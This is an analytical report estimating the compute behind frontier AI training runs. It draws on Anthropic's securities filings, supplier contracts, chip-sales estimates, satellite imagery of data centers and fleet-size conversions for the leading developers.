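In spring 2024, Amodei told the journalist Ezra Klein that current models cost about $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two or three, and that models already in training cost closer to $1 billion. He expected costs of $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A few months later, he suggested on a podcast that runs costing $10 billion or $100 billion would happen in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*.

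He was more cautious by the end of the year. According to Marketing AI Institute, he guessed in a later interview that runs cost about $1 billion and would cost a few billion in 2025 and more in 2026. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, he spoke of models costing $10 billion to train, "which now we're getting to".

Epoch AI's estimates of the largest runs allow a rough check. Our World in Data reported on December 2, 2026 that the highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table converts this estimate and the one for Grok 4 into dollars, assuming H100s at 40% utilization. The last column gives the price of enough chips, at $25,000 each, to finish the run in 100 days.

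| Model | Release | Operations | Rent at $2 an hour | Purchase of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $0.7 billion | $3.6 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | $1.3 billion | $6.8 billion |

Amodei did not define the cost in the quoted remarks. If he meant the computing used by the run, $1 billion runs arrived one or two years later than he expected, and his forecast for 2026 was four to eight times too high. If he meant the price of the chips, $6.8 billion falls within his range. Neither interpretation supports the most extreme forecast. A run with $100 billion of rented computing would perform about 7 × 10^28 operations, about 77 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

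The check can't rule out a more expensive run that nobody has identified. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no estimate of training compute, and that many of the models without one are the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

Amodei's forecast was much too high for most of Anthropic's own runs. At the same price and utilization, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, close to the $100 million he gave for a typical model in 2024. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer operations than that.

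## What securities filings say about contracted capacity

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part, the prospectus, describes the company's business, finances and risks to investors. The SEC received Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, and the company amended it at least three times in November. These documents include details that its announcements had mostly left out, such as when payments for computing are due and how the contracts can end.

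### Why a prospectus is better evidence than a press release

Investors can sue over a prospectus more easily than over a press release. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can claim damages for a material error or omission in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too. For a misleading press release, investors generally have to show that someone lied or was reckless.

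The SEC doesn't vouch for the figures in filings. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". But SEC staff do review drafts and ask about gaps. In May 2026, after SpaceX disclosed Anthropic's payments for capacity in the Colossus data centers, the staff asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing the contract itself, according to letters cited by Cape Fear Advisors.

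The figures can also change until the shares go on sale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, reported that a draft put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $111 billion. The figure was $114.5 billion in the S-1 of October 26 and $121.3 billion in the amendment a week later, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The two companies amended their contract through October, so the increase probably reflects new purchases rather than a corrected mistake. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, the third amendment, still stated that its information "is not complete and may be changed".

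### Purchase commitments and leases

Analysts have to use Anthropic's contracts to judge how fast it is expanding. Capital spending, the usual guide for a cloud company, is almost useless for Anthropic because other companies own nearly all the chips and buildings it uses. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure but only $482 million on property and equipment, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

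Some contracts for computing capacity are purchase commitments, which are promises to buy a fixed or minimum amount of something, such as cloud services. Anthropic's purchase commitments grew from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion on June 30, 2026. Other contracts are leases, which give the company the use of a particular building or set of chips. A lease goes on the balance sheet only when the owner makes the asset available. Until then, it appears in the notes to the accounts. Anthropic's leases that had not yet begun grew from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion over the same six months.

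Agreements signed or amended after June 30 added about $245 billion in minimum obligations. The three figures sum to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures in the filing overlap, so that total may count some contracts more than once.

Journalists therefore reported very different totals. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* appeared before the filing. Parekh's total from the draft was up to $750 billion, including up to $150 billion still under negotiation. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) used the S-1 itself and added $417 billion of contracts to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. It dated the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, which can't be right, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases totaled at most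 $105 billion that day.

Anthropic gave its own total on November 2: $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all" of it for computing and infrastructure.

### The $900.9 billion and when it falls due

On November 10, Anthropic raised its total compute commitments to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due within 12 months of September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The other rows of the table are calculated by subtraction.

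| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Half of the money is due after 2030. Much of this probably pays for buildings and electricity, since those contracts last longest. Anthropic leases TPUs for five years through Broadcom-supported financing, while some of its power and data center agreements run for 20 years, with annual price increases. Some also require it to pay for fuel for on-site gas generators, with no upper limit. Money due in 2040 may therefore pay for power at a site that has replaced its chips several times by then.

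The lower average after 2030 doesn't mean that Anthropic expects to need less computing. It has simply signed fewer contracts that far ahead.

### Minimum payments and conditions

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for a minimum amount of capacity even if it uses less. Anthropic's contracts with its three largest cloud suppliers all set such minimums. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes these minimums from the November 2 amendment and averages them over each contract's term.

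| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic buys less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, called a "true-up". For example, if it bought only $100 billion of services under the Google contract, it would still owe the remaining $21.3 billion. Anthropic can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The Microsoft contract is looser, because Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

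The three minimums make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion, and some of the rest is less certain. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, or 24%, falls under agreements that one side can terminate or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier raising money, securing a site or obtaining a permit. These agreements account for only $4.3 billion, or 6%, of the $69.8 billion that was then due within 12 months, so the payments due soonest are also the firmest. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed value.

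Anthropic's customers have made no similar commitment. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. If many did, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips that had been serving them, and it could use those chips for a larger training run at little extra cost. A fall in demand could therefore make the next run larger, at least until the company ran short of money.

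Amodei has tried to avoid having too much capacity. He said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, that it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. If so, its contracts should usually provide less capacity than it ends up needing, although it signed most of them after he said this.

### The Colossus lease from both sides

SpaceX's prospectus preceded Anthropic's by several months and contains terms that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two Colossus data centers through May 2029, and either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* restates the price as $15 billion a year and up to $45 billion over the term. Because of the notice period, however, Anthropic is committed to only about three months' rent at any time, or $3.75 billion.

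The clause also matters for training, because if SpaceX gave notice just after a four-month run began, Anthropic could lose the chips before the run finished. Anthropic might prefer to use Colossus for inference, which is easier to move to another data center, and keep its longest runs on capacity that the supplier can't withdraw.

By October the arrangement had grown. According to Forlini, Anthropic's S-1 shows a series of deals with SpaceX since May for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, more than two and a half times the $45 billion implied by SpaceX's prospectus. The prospectus came out before most of the deals, so the difference doesn't mean that either company misreported. The larger figure presumably includes the original lease, so adding the two would count $45 billion twice.

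Anthropic's filing lists $4.3 billion in conditional payments under terminable agreements over the next 12 months. That total cannot include a full year of the original Colossus rent, which would be $15 billion. The companies may have changed the exit terms since SpaceX's prospectus, or Anthropic may have counted only the rent for the notice period, which at $3.75 billion would fit within the total. In the second case, the $900.9 billion would leave out most of the rent Anthropic expects to pay for Colossus.

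There is also some evidence that the money is being paid. Parekh reported in October that SpaceX's AI business had driven the company's first profit since going public.

### Supplier backlogs and double counting

Suppliers disclose the same contracts as backlog, the revenue that customers have promised but the supplier has not yet earned. Amazon's cloud had a backlog of roughly $578 billion on September 30, 2026, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals about 19% of it. The two figures are compatible, but this is a weak test, because a backlog of $200 billion or $1 trillion could also have included Anthropic's contract.

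A cloud company's backlog covers all its customers, so it reveals little about any one developer. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion at Microsoft, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to spend $250 billion there. Together these commitments come to nearly $295 billion, before any other customer's orders. If Microsoft's backlog rose by $50 billion, outsiders would need a customer's filing to tell which developer had signed, or whether the increase came from ordinary businesses. OpenAI's order from Oracle is even harder to trace because OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through journalists rather than an SEC filing, which leaves outsiders with no matching schedule of what OpenAI owes Oracle and when.

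Suppliers may also leave customers' names out of their filings. CoreWeave announced its contract with Anthropic in April 2026, and press reports valued it at $6.8 billion. When Cape Fear Advisors searched CoreWeave's 2026 filings in July, it found no mention of Anthropic. Broadcom named Anthropic in its press release about the chip-leasing deal but wrote only "a customer" in the filing. A press release can therefore be the better source for identifying the customer, even when the filing is the better source for the contract's terms.

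Adding up the commitments reported in several companies' filings can count the same chips more than once. For example, a developer might promise $10 billion to a large cloud provider, which rents the chips from a specialist cloud for $8 billion. The developer would report a $10 billion obligation, the large provider a $10 billion backlog, and the specialist an $8 billion backlog. These total $28 billion, but the developer would receive $10 billion of computing. Microsoft rents some of its GPU capacity from other companies, so its backlog may well overlap with theirs.

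Adding up gigawatts raises a similar problem even within one company. Under an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and places them in dedicated data centers that its partners run. Rent under these agreements totals $125.2 billion over five years, according to Forlini. The lease on a building and the lease on the chips inside it are separate costs, so it is correct to add their dollar amounts. But if each lease is for 1 gigawatt, Anthropic still gets only 1 gigawatt of capacity.

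### What the filings leave out

Anthropic has disclosed roughly how it divided its past computing. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Research and development includes experiments as well as final runs, so this split doesn't give the cost of a single model. There is no such split for the $900.9 billion, and Anthropic may not know it yet, because it will depend on how many customers the company has.

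Much of the future capacity also has no chips chosen for it yet. Anthropic's strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", and it runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A building it leased in 2026 can take whichever of these is available when construction ends. Until Anthropic chooses the chips, nobody can use the building's rent to work out how many operations it will supply.

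Delivery dates are also vague. The leases that had not begun by June 30 start sometime between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic says it arranges computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of what it signed in the autumn of 2026 should arrive between late 2027 and early 2028. Some could arrive later. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that part of the GPU capacity it rents from others was behind schedule, and several of Anthropic's suppliers still need outside financing to buy chips or build. In an earlier issue of the same newsletter, Parekh put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. By those figures, about two thirds of the 2028 capacity arrives after 2026.

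### The next year's payments and the next run

These obligations are best compared with what Anthropic already spends. Its computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's Josh You annualizes to close to $40 billion in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The $900.9 billion in obligations is 23 times that rate, but only $70.7 billion, or 1.8 times the rate, is due in the next 12 months.

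Actual spending could well be higher, because Anthropic can sign more contracts during the year. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing bill, on capacity under short-term commitments. That capacity cost significantly more than the same computing under its multiyear contracts, which suggests Anthropic was willing to pay extra to get chips quickly. If its spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach roughly $100 billion over the 12 months, and the payments in the filing would make up about 70% of that.

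The table converts the sums into training run sizes, using the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a $5 billion commitment: H100s at $2 an hour, a third of them working on one run for 100 days, and 40% utilization.

| Sum treated as one year's rent | H100s | Run size |
|---|---|---|
| $17.8 billion (first half of 2026, annualized) | 1.0 million | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| $70.7 billion (due within 12 months) | 4.0 million | 4.6 × 10^27 |
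| $900.9 billion (all obligations) | 51 million | 5.9 × 10^28 |

Using the headline total as a yearly budget makes the run almost 13 times too large, even if every other assumption is right. The first row suggests that the other assumptions are probably wrong too. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, less than a tenth of what the calculation gives for the first half of that year. Anthropic evidently used far less than a third of its computing for a typical final run, or the run lasted far less than 100 days.

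The filing is more useful for estimating growth. If Anthropic spent the same share of its money on its largest run as before, the payments already due would fund a run about 1.8 times as large as its third-quarter spending did. The increase could be somewhat greater if cheaper multiyear contracts replaced the short-term ones.

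## Counting chips and observing data centers

Contracts show what a developer has agreed to pay for, but much of that capacity doesn't exist yet. To estimate what is already running, analysts count the chips manufacturers have sold and study the data centers that hold them. They also infer the number of chips from what is known about a developer's power use or spending.

### From chip sales to working chips

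Nvidia rarely discloses how many AI chips it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. It takes what Nvidia earns from AI computing hardware each quarter, splits that revenue among chip generations using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an average price. In late 2025, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low. Epoch AI may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation or assumed too high a price for Blackwell.

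Counting other manufacturers' chips requires different methods. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so analysts estimate Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, and the price of each chip from production costs plus Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed a total of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates for the Chinese company Huawei.

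Epoch AI estimates who owns the Nvidia chips from analysts' estimates of each large customer's share, adjusted slightly for the customer's capital spending. Even a perfect list of owners would reveal little about the compute available to OpenAI and Anthropic, because they rent nearly all their chips.

Chips also take time to come into use after they are sold. Nvidia may record the sale when a server maker receives the chips, before they are built into servers, shipped and installed. CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Technical faults can make the wait much longer. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months after cloud companies had received them.

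Because sales are growing so fast, the delay between a chip's sale and its first use strongly affects estimates of how many are running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million of them were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

Epoch AI points out that an average delay can mislead when some chips take much longer than others to start running. Suppose that cumulative sales tripled in a year to 20 million chips, and that a third of all chips start running immediately and the rest a year after sale. About 11 million would be running. An analyst who applied a one-year delay to every chip would get fewer than 7 million.

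### Satellite images and permits

Large AI data centers are hard to hide. Analysts distinguish them from warehouses by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. The cooling units also give a rough measure of capacity, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates how much heat each unit can remove from features such as the number and size of its fans, and then calculates

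power for computing = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. A Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, which provide an estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out to about 212 megawatts.

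Few estimates are that close. Estimates based on equipment specifications can be off by a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of reference values, although it had used those same values to adjust its method. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts of power, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

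Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the method doesn't work on them. Amazon uses these buildings in New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest site of Project Rainier, the group of data centers it built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead tracks the construction of each building and applies a rule of thumb that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. By that rule, seven buildings with 300,000 H100-equivalents were running in June 2025. In October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Those chips are equivalent to about 330,000 H100s when compared by 8-bit speed, so the estimate was within 10%.

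Permits add details that images can't show. A data center in the United States normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the permit gives their number and power. The generators can often power the whole site, but at the largest sites they increasingly power only part of it. Permits also describe plans, which may be scaled back or delayed.

Grid power records can omit much of a data center's supply. According to the data center tracker Cleanview, a utility document from May 2025 showed that Colossus 1 in Memphis was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid and that xAI had requested 150 more. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, so a search of Tennessee permits alone would have missed them.

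Estimates are more reliable when several sources agree. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compared images from June 2026 with SpaceX's prospectus. The cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of computing, and the turbines about 900. The servers described in the prospectus needed at least 830 megawatts, or 946 with networks and other computing equipment. Epoch AI used 946, which is 11% more than the cooling calculation supports. For Stargate's site in Abilene, Epoch AI had figures from six sources, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and used 147.

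Outsiders can check much of this work because the method is public, although the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that it doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its results to companies.

Coverage has improved quickly. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. By December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its newer data center database covered 46% of working AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Sites under 100 megawatts are the easiest to miss, and together they could hold a lot of capacity.

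### Converting OpenAI's gigawatts into chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It gave the figures in gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts them.

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.74 million |

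Power roughly tripled each year while computing capacity roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt.

The conversion depends on which chips the power supplied. OpenAI rented mostly Nvidia chips, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling at the time, adjusted for the delay before operation. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and another 14% for networks and other computing equipment. A GB200 chip needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had an estimated 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for each Blackwell chip:

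(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 watts) ≈ 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt

At that rate, 1,900 megawatts supplies about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The full calculation gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This estimate is slightly lower partly because it also includes less efficient A100s. The same power would have supplied 1.3 million H100-equivalents if OpenAI had used only H100s, and 2.3 million if it had used only GB200s.

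OpenAI did not specify whether its gigawatt figures covered only computing equipment or the whole facility. Epoch AI considers computing equipment alone much more likely. If the figures also included cooling and the building's other needs, the number of chips would be up to about 30% lower.

Spending offers a second route to the same number. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A year's total reflects the average number of chips during the year, so an analyst has to work out the rate of spending at the end of it. If spending grew smoothly, it had reached about $24.4 billion a year by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis put the rent for an H100 at $1.70 an hour that October, which gives

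$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.6 million H100s

Epoch AI's more detailed version, which allows for different prices and growth patterns, gives 1.64 million. This is very close to the estimate from power, but the two are not fully independent, because Epoch chose its interpretation of OpenAI's gigawatts partly because it fitted the spending better. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Still, the 2025 figure seems unlikely to be off by a factor of two.

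### How much the leading developers had

Anthropic has not published a comparable figure. The main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI was estimating a competitor's capacity and may have been biased. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which supply about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which supply about 977. The result is 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

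Anthropic's reported spending suggests a lower number. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although by the memo's figures it had 74% as much power. If its spending grew smoothly from $2.5 billion in 2024 and each H100 rented for $1.70 an hour, it could have paid for only about 720,000 H100s by the end of 2025. To afford 1.19 million, it would have had to pay about $1.03 an hour for each. That price is possible because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Its spending may also have risen sharply late in the year, which would have paid for more chips by year-end.

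The data centers support the higher number. New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Claude was running on 1 million Trainium2 chips across three states. Those chips have about as much computing power as 660,000 H100s, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs. The May study's cautious figure of "1 million or more" therefore looks sound.

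Google and Meta own more than enough chips for a frontier training run, but outsiders don't know how they divide them among different uses. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which an estimated 3.4 million were running. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI estimates that 46% of the running chips served Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, but considers anything from a third to two thirds plausible. Meta uses a large share of its chips to select posts and advertisements for users, and the estimate of its laboratory's share is about as uncertain.

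xAI is easier to estimate because most of its chips were in the two Colossus data centers. These are the September 2026 estimates for the end of 2025, with xAI under its new name, SpaceXAI.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
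| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

In its May study, Epoch AI concluded that the five AI developers with the most computing power in the world probably had less than half of all working AI computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, or 20% to 30% of the total, with OpenAI alone holding 10% to 15%. The laboratories at Google and Meta had roughly another 15%. Including the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers might add as much as another 5%.

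The world's remaining AI chips probably go to smaller language model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and other uses such as recommendations, image generation, biology and robotics. The leading developers can therefore expand somewhat by taking a larger share of the existing supply.

The conclusion depends on the delay between sale and operation. The five estimates in the table sum to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the total if 16 million were running, but 51% if only 12 million were. The 51% figure is somewhat too high, because the longer delay it assumes would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. "Less than half" is still the better guess, but not by a wide margin.

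### The largest data centers in late 2026

In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. These were the five largest.

| Data center | Owner of the chips | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 megawatts | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 megawatts | 818,000 |
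| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 megawatts | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 megawatts | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 megawatts | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has 26% more power than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity, because its Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt than Abilene's Nvidia Blackwell chips. Ranking the two sites by power would put them in the wrong order for training. Chinese sites are much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

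Rankings also change quickly. Earlier in November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, with 946 megawatts. Analysts sometimes disagree. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 gigawatt, but SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

Some of the capacity listed as current is inferred rather than observed. The latest high-resolution image on Epoch AI's October page about New Carlisle was from June, and it showed two buildings with roofs but unfinished generators and cooling. Epoch AI counted both as operating from October by applying its rule of thumb and allowing four months for the remaining work. The two buildings account for 127 of the site's 1,037 megawatts.

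Forecasts for individual sites have had mixed results. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July, and it appears to have done so in June. Prometheus was forecast to reach 1 million by October but was at 770,000 in the late November list. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was forecast to have 990,000 by mid-November but isn't among the five largest. Some of these differences may come from revised estimates rather than late construction. SemiAnalysis's forecasts for all the large companies combined changed much less, probably because early and late sites partly cancel out.

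### The most that a whole fleet could do

A developer's fleet sets an upper limit on its next run. One million H100-equivalents at 40% utilization for 90 days (7.78 million seconds) would perform

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^27 operations

This limit is based on the H100's 16-bit speed. If 8-bit training is about a third faster in practice, as in Nvidia's tests, the limit rises to about 4 × 10^27.

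| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.19 million | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.475 million | 4.6 × 10^27 |

Actual training runs have used far less compute than the developers' fleets could supply. GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations, which is 17% of what OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done in 90 days, and the fleet had grown by the time the model came out. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 3% of the corresponding figure for Anthropic's fleet.

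No developer is known to have used its whole fleet of chips for one training run. To do so, OpenAI would have to stop serving around a billion users for three months and leave its researchers without chips for experiments. Serving users took about half of its computing in 2025. Anthropic would also have to combine several suppliers' chips in one run, which is difficult.

Even a cluster built for training may not all be used for one model. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said would train frontier models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000.

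A developer with fewer users can come closer to its whole-fleet limit. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100-equivalents from February 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 that July. If the estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4 is right, the run would have taken the whole site about 72 days at 40% utilization, or half the time between those dates. The limit is therefore a better guide to the largest run at a young company like xAI than at OpenAI or Google.

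### Which developer and which job

Analysts can usually use images and permits to establish that a large site exists, roughly how much computing it can support and, to within a few months, when it began operating. This is enough to rule out a site whose buildings were unfinished at the time of a training run. Finding out who uses a site is much harder, because cloud companies often keep their customers secret.

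Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* estimates that Amazon's data center in Madison County, Mississippi, has 214,000 H100-equivalents, and it marks Anthropic as the site's "speculative" user. Epoch's table of record-holding data centers names Anthropic without saying that the link is speculative. An analyst who relied on the table might count the whole site as part of Anthropic's fleet, which would add almost half as much capacity as the Trainium chips seen in Indiana provided at the end of 2025.

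A site can also change users without changing its appearance. In May 2026, Anthropic leased Colossus 1, which had about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That was nearly half the size of xAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and almost a quarter the size of Anthropic's. The table of records now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in its entries for 2024, when xAI was using the site to train its own models. Anyone who used those entries to estimate past training runs would credit xAI's compute to Anthropic.

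Several developers may share a site. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, a programming-tool maker that SpaceX acquired, all use Colossus 2. OpenAI and Microsoft share Fairwater Atlanta. Without the contracts, outsiders can't tell how much of a site's capacity each developer has.

It is harder still to determine what the chips are being used for. Drones with thermal cameras can help show that a building is operating, but chips produce heat whether they are training a model, running experiments or answering users. Cooling equipment shows the most heat a site can handle, not how much it produces on a given day. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance bring average power use down to 60% to 80% of capacity. Even an exact count of the chips at Colossus 2 would be consistent with one enormous training run, dozens of smaller ones or no training at all.

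## How developers divide computing between research, training and users

To estimate a model's size from the size of its developer's fleet, an analyst also has to know what share of the fleet's time went to the final run. This share is the least certain factor in the calculation, because guesses about the others are seldom off by much more than a factor of two, while the share varies far more. If the estimate of Grok 4's size is right, the model took about 80% of what Colossus 1 could do in 90 days, while most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 3% of what Anthropic's fleet could do in the same time.

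A developer can also change the share within days, without signing a contract or putting up a building that outsiders might notice.

### The uses that compete for chips

Researchers test ideas in small training runs, then retest the promising ones at larger sizes. Before a final run, they do trial runs, often called derisking runs, to find problems while fixing them still takes little computing. Developers also train some models they never release.

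The final run includes reinforcement learning, which takes more chip time than its operation count suggests because much of each chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle while the model writes attempts at tasks. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes, in its cost estimates for two Chinese developers, utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining but mostly below 20% for reinforcement learning.

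Developers also use models to write training data. If the model that writes the text is the same size as the one that learns from it, and the developer keeps all the text, generating each token takes a third as many operations as training on it. The rest of the chips serve the company's own staff and its users, some of whom pay nothing.

Companies generally count reinforcement learning and data generation as research and development in their accounts, although the chips doing this work spend much of their time on inference. "Inference spending" in press reports therefore usually means the cost of serving users.

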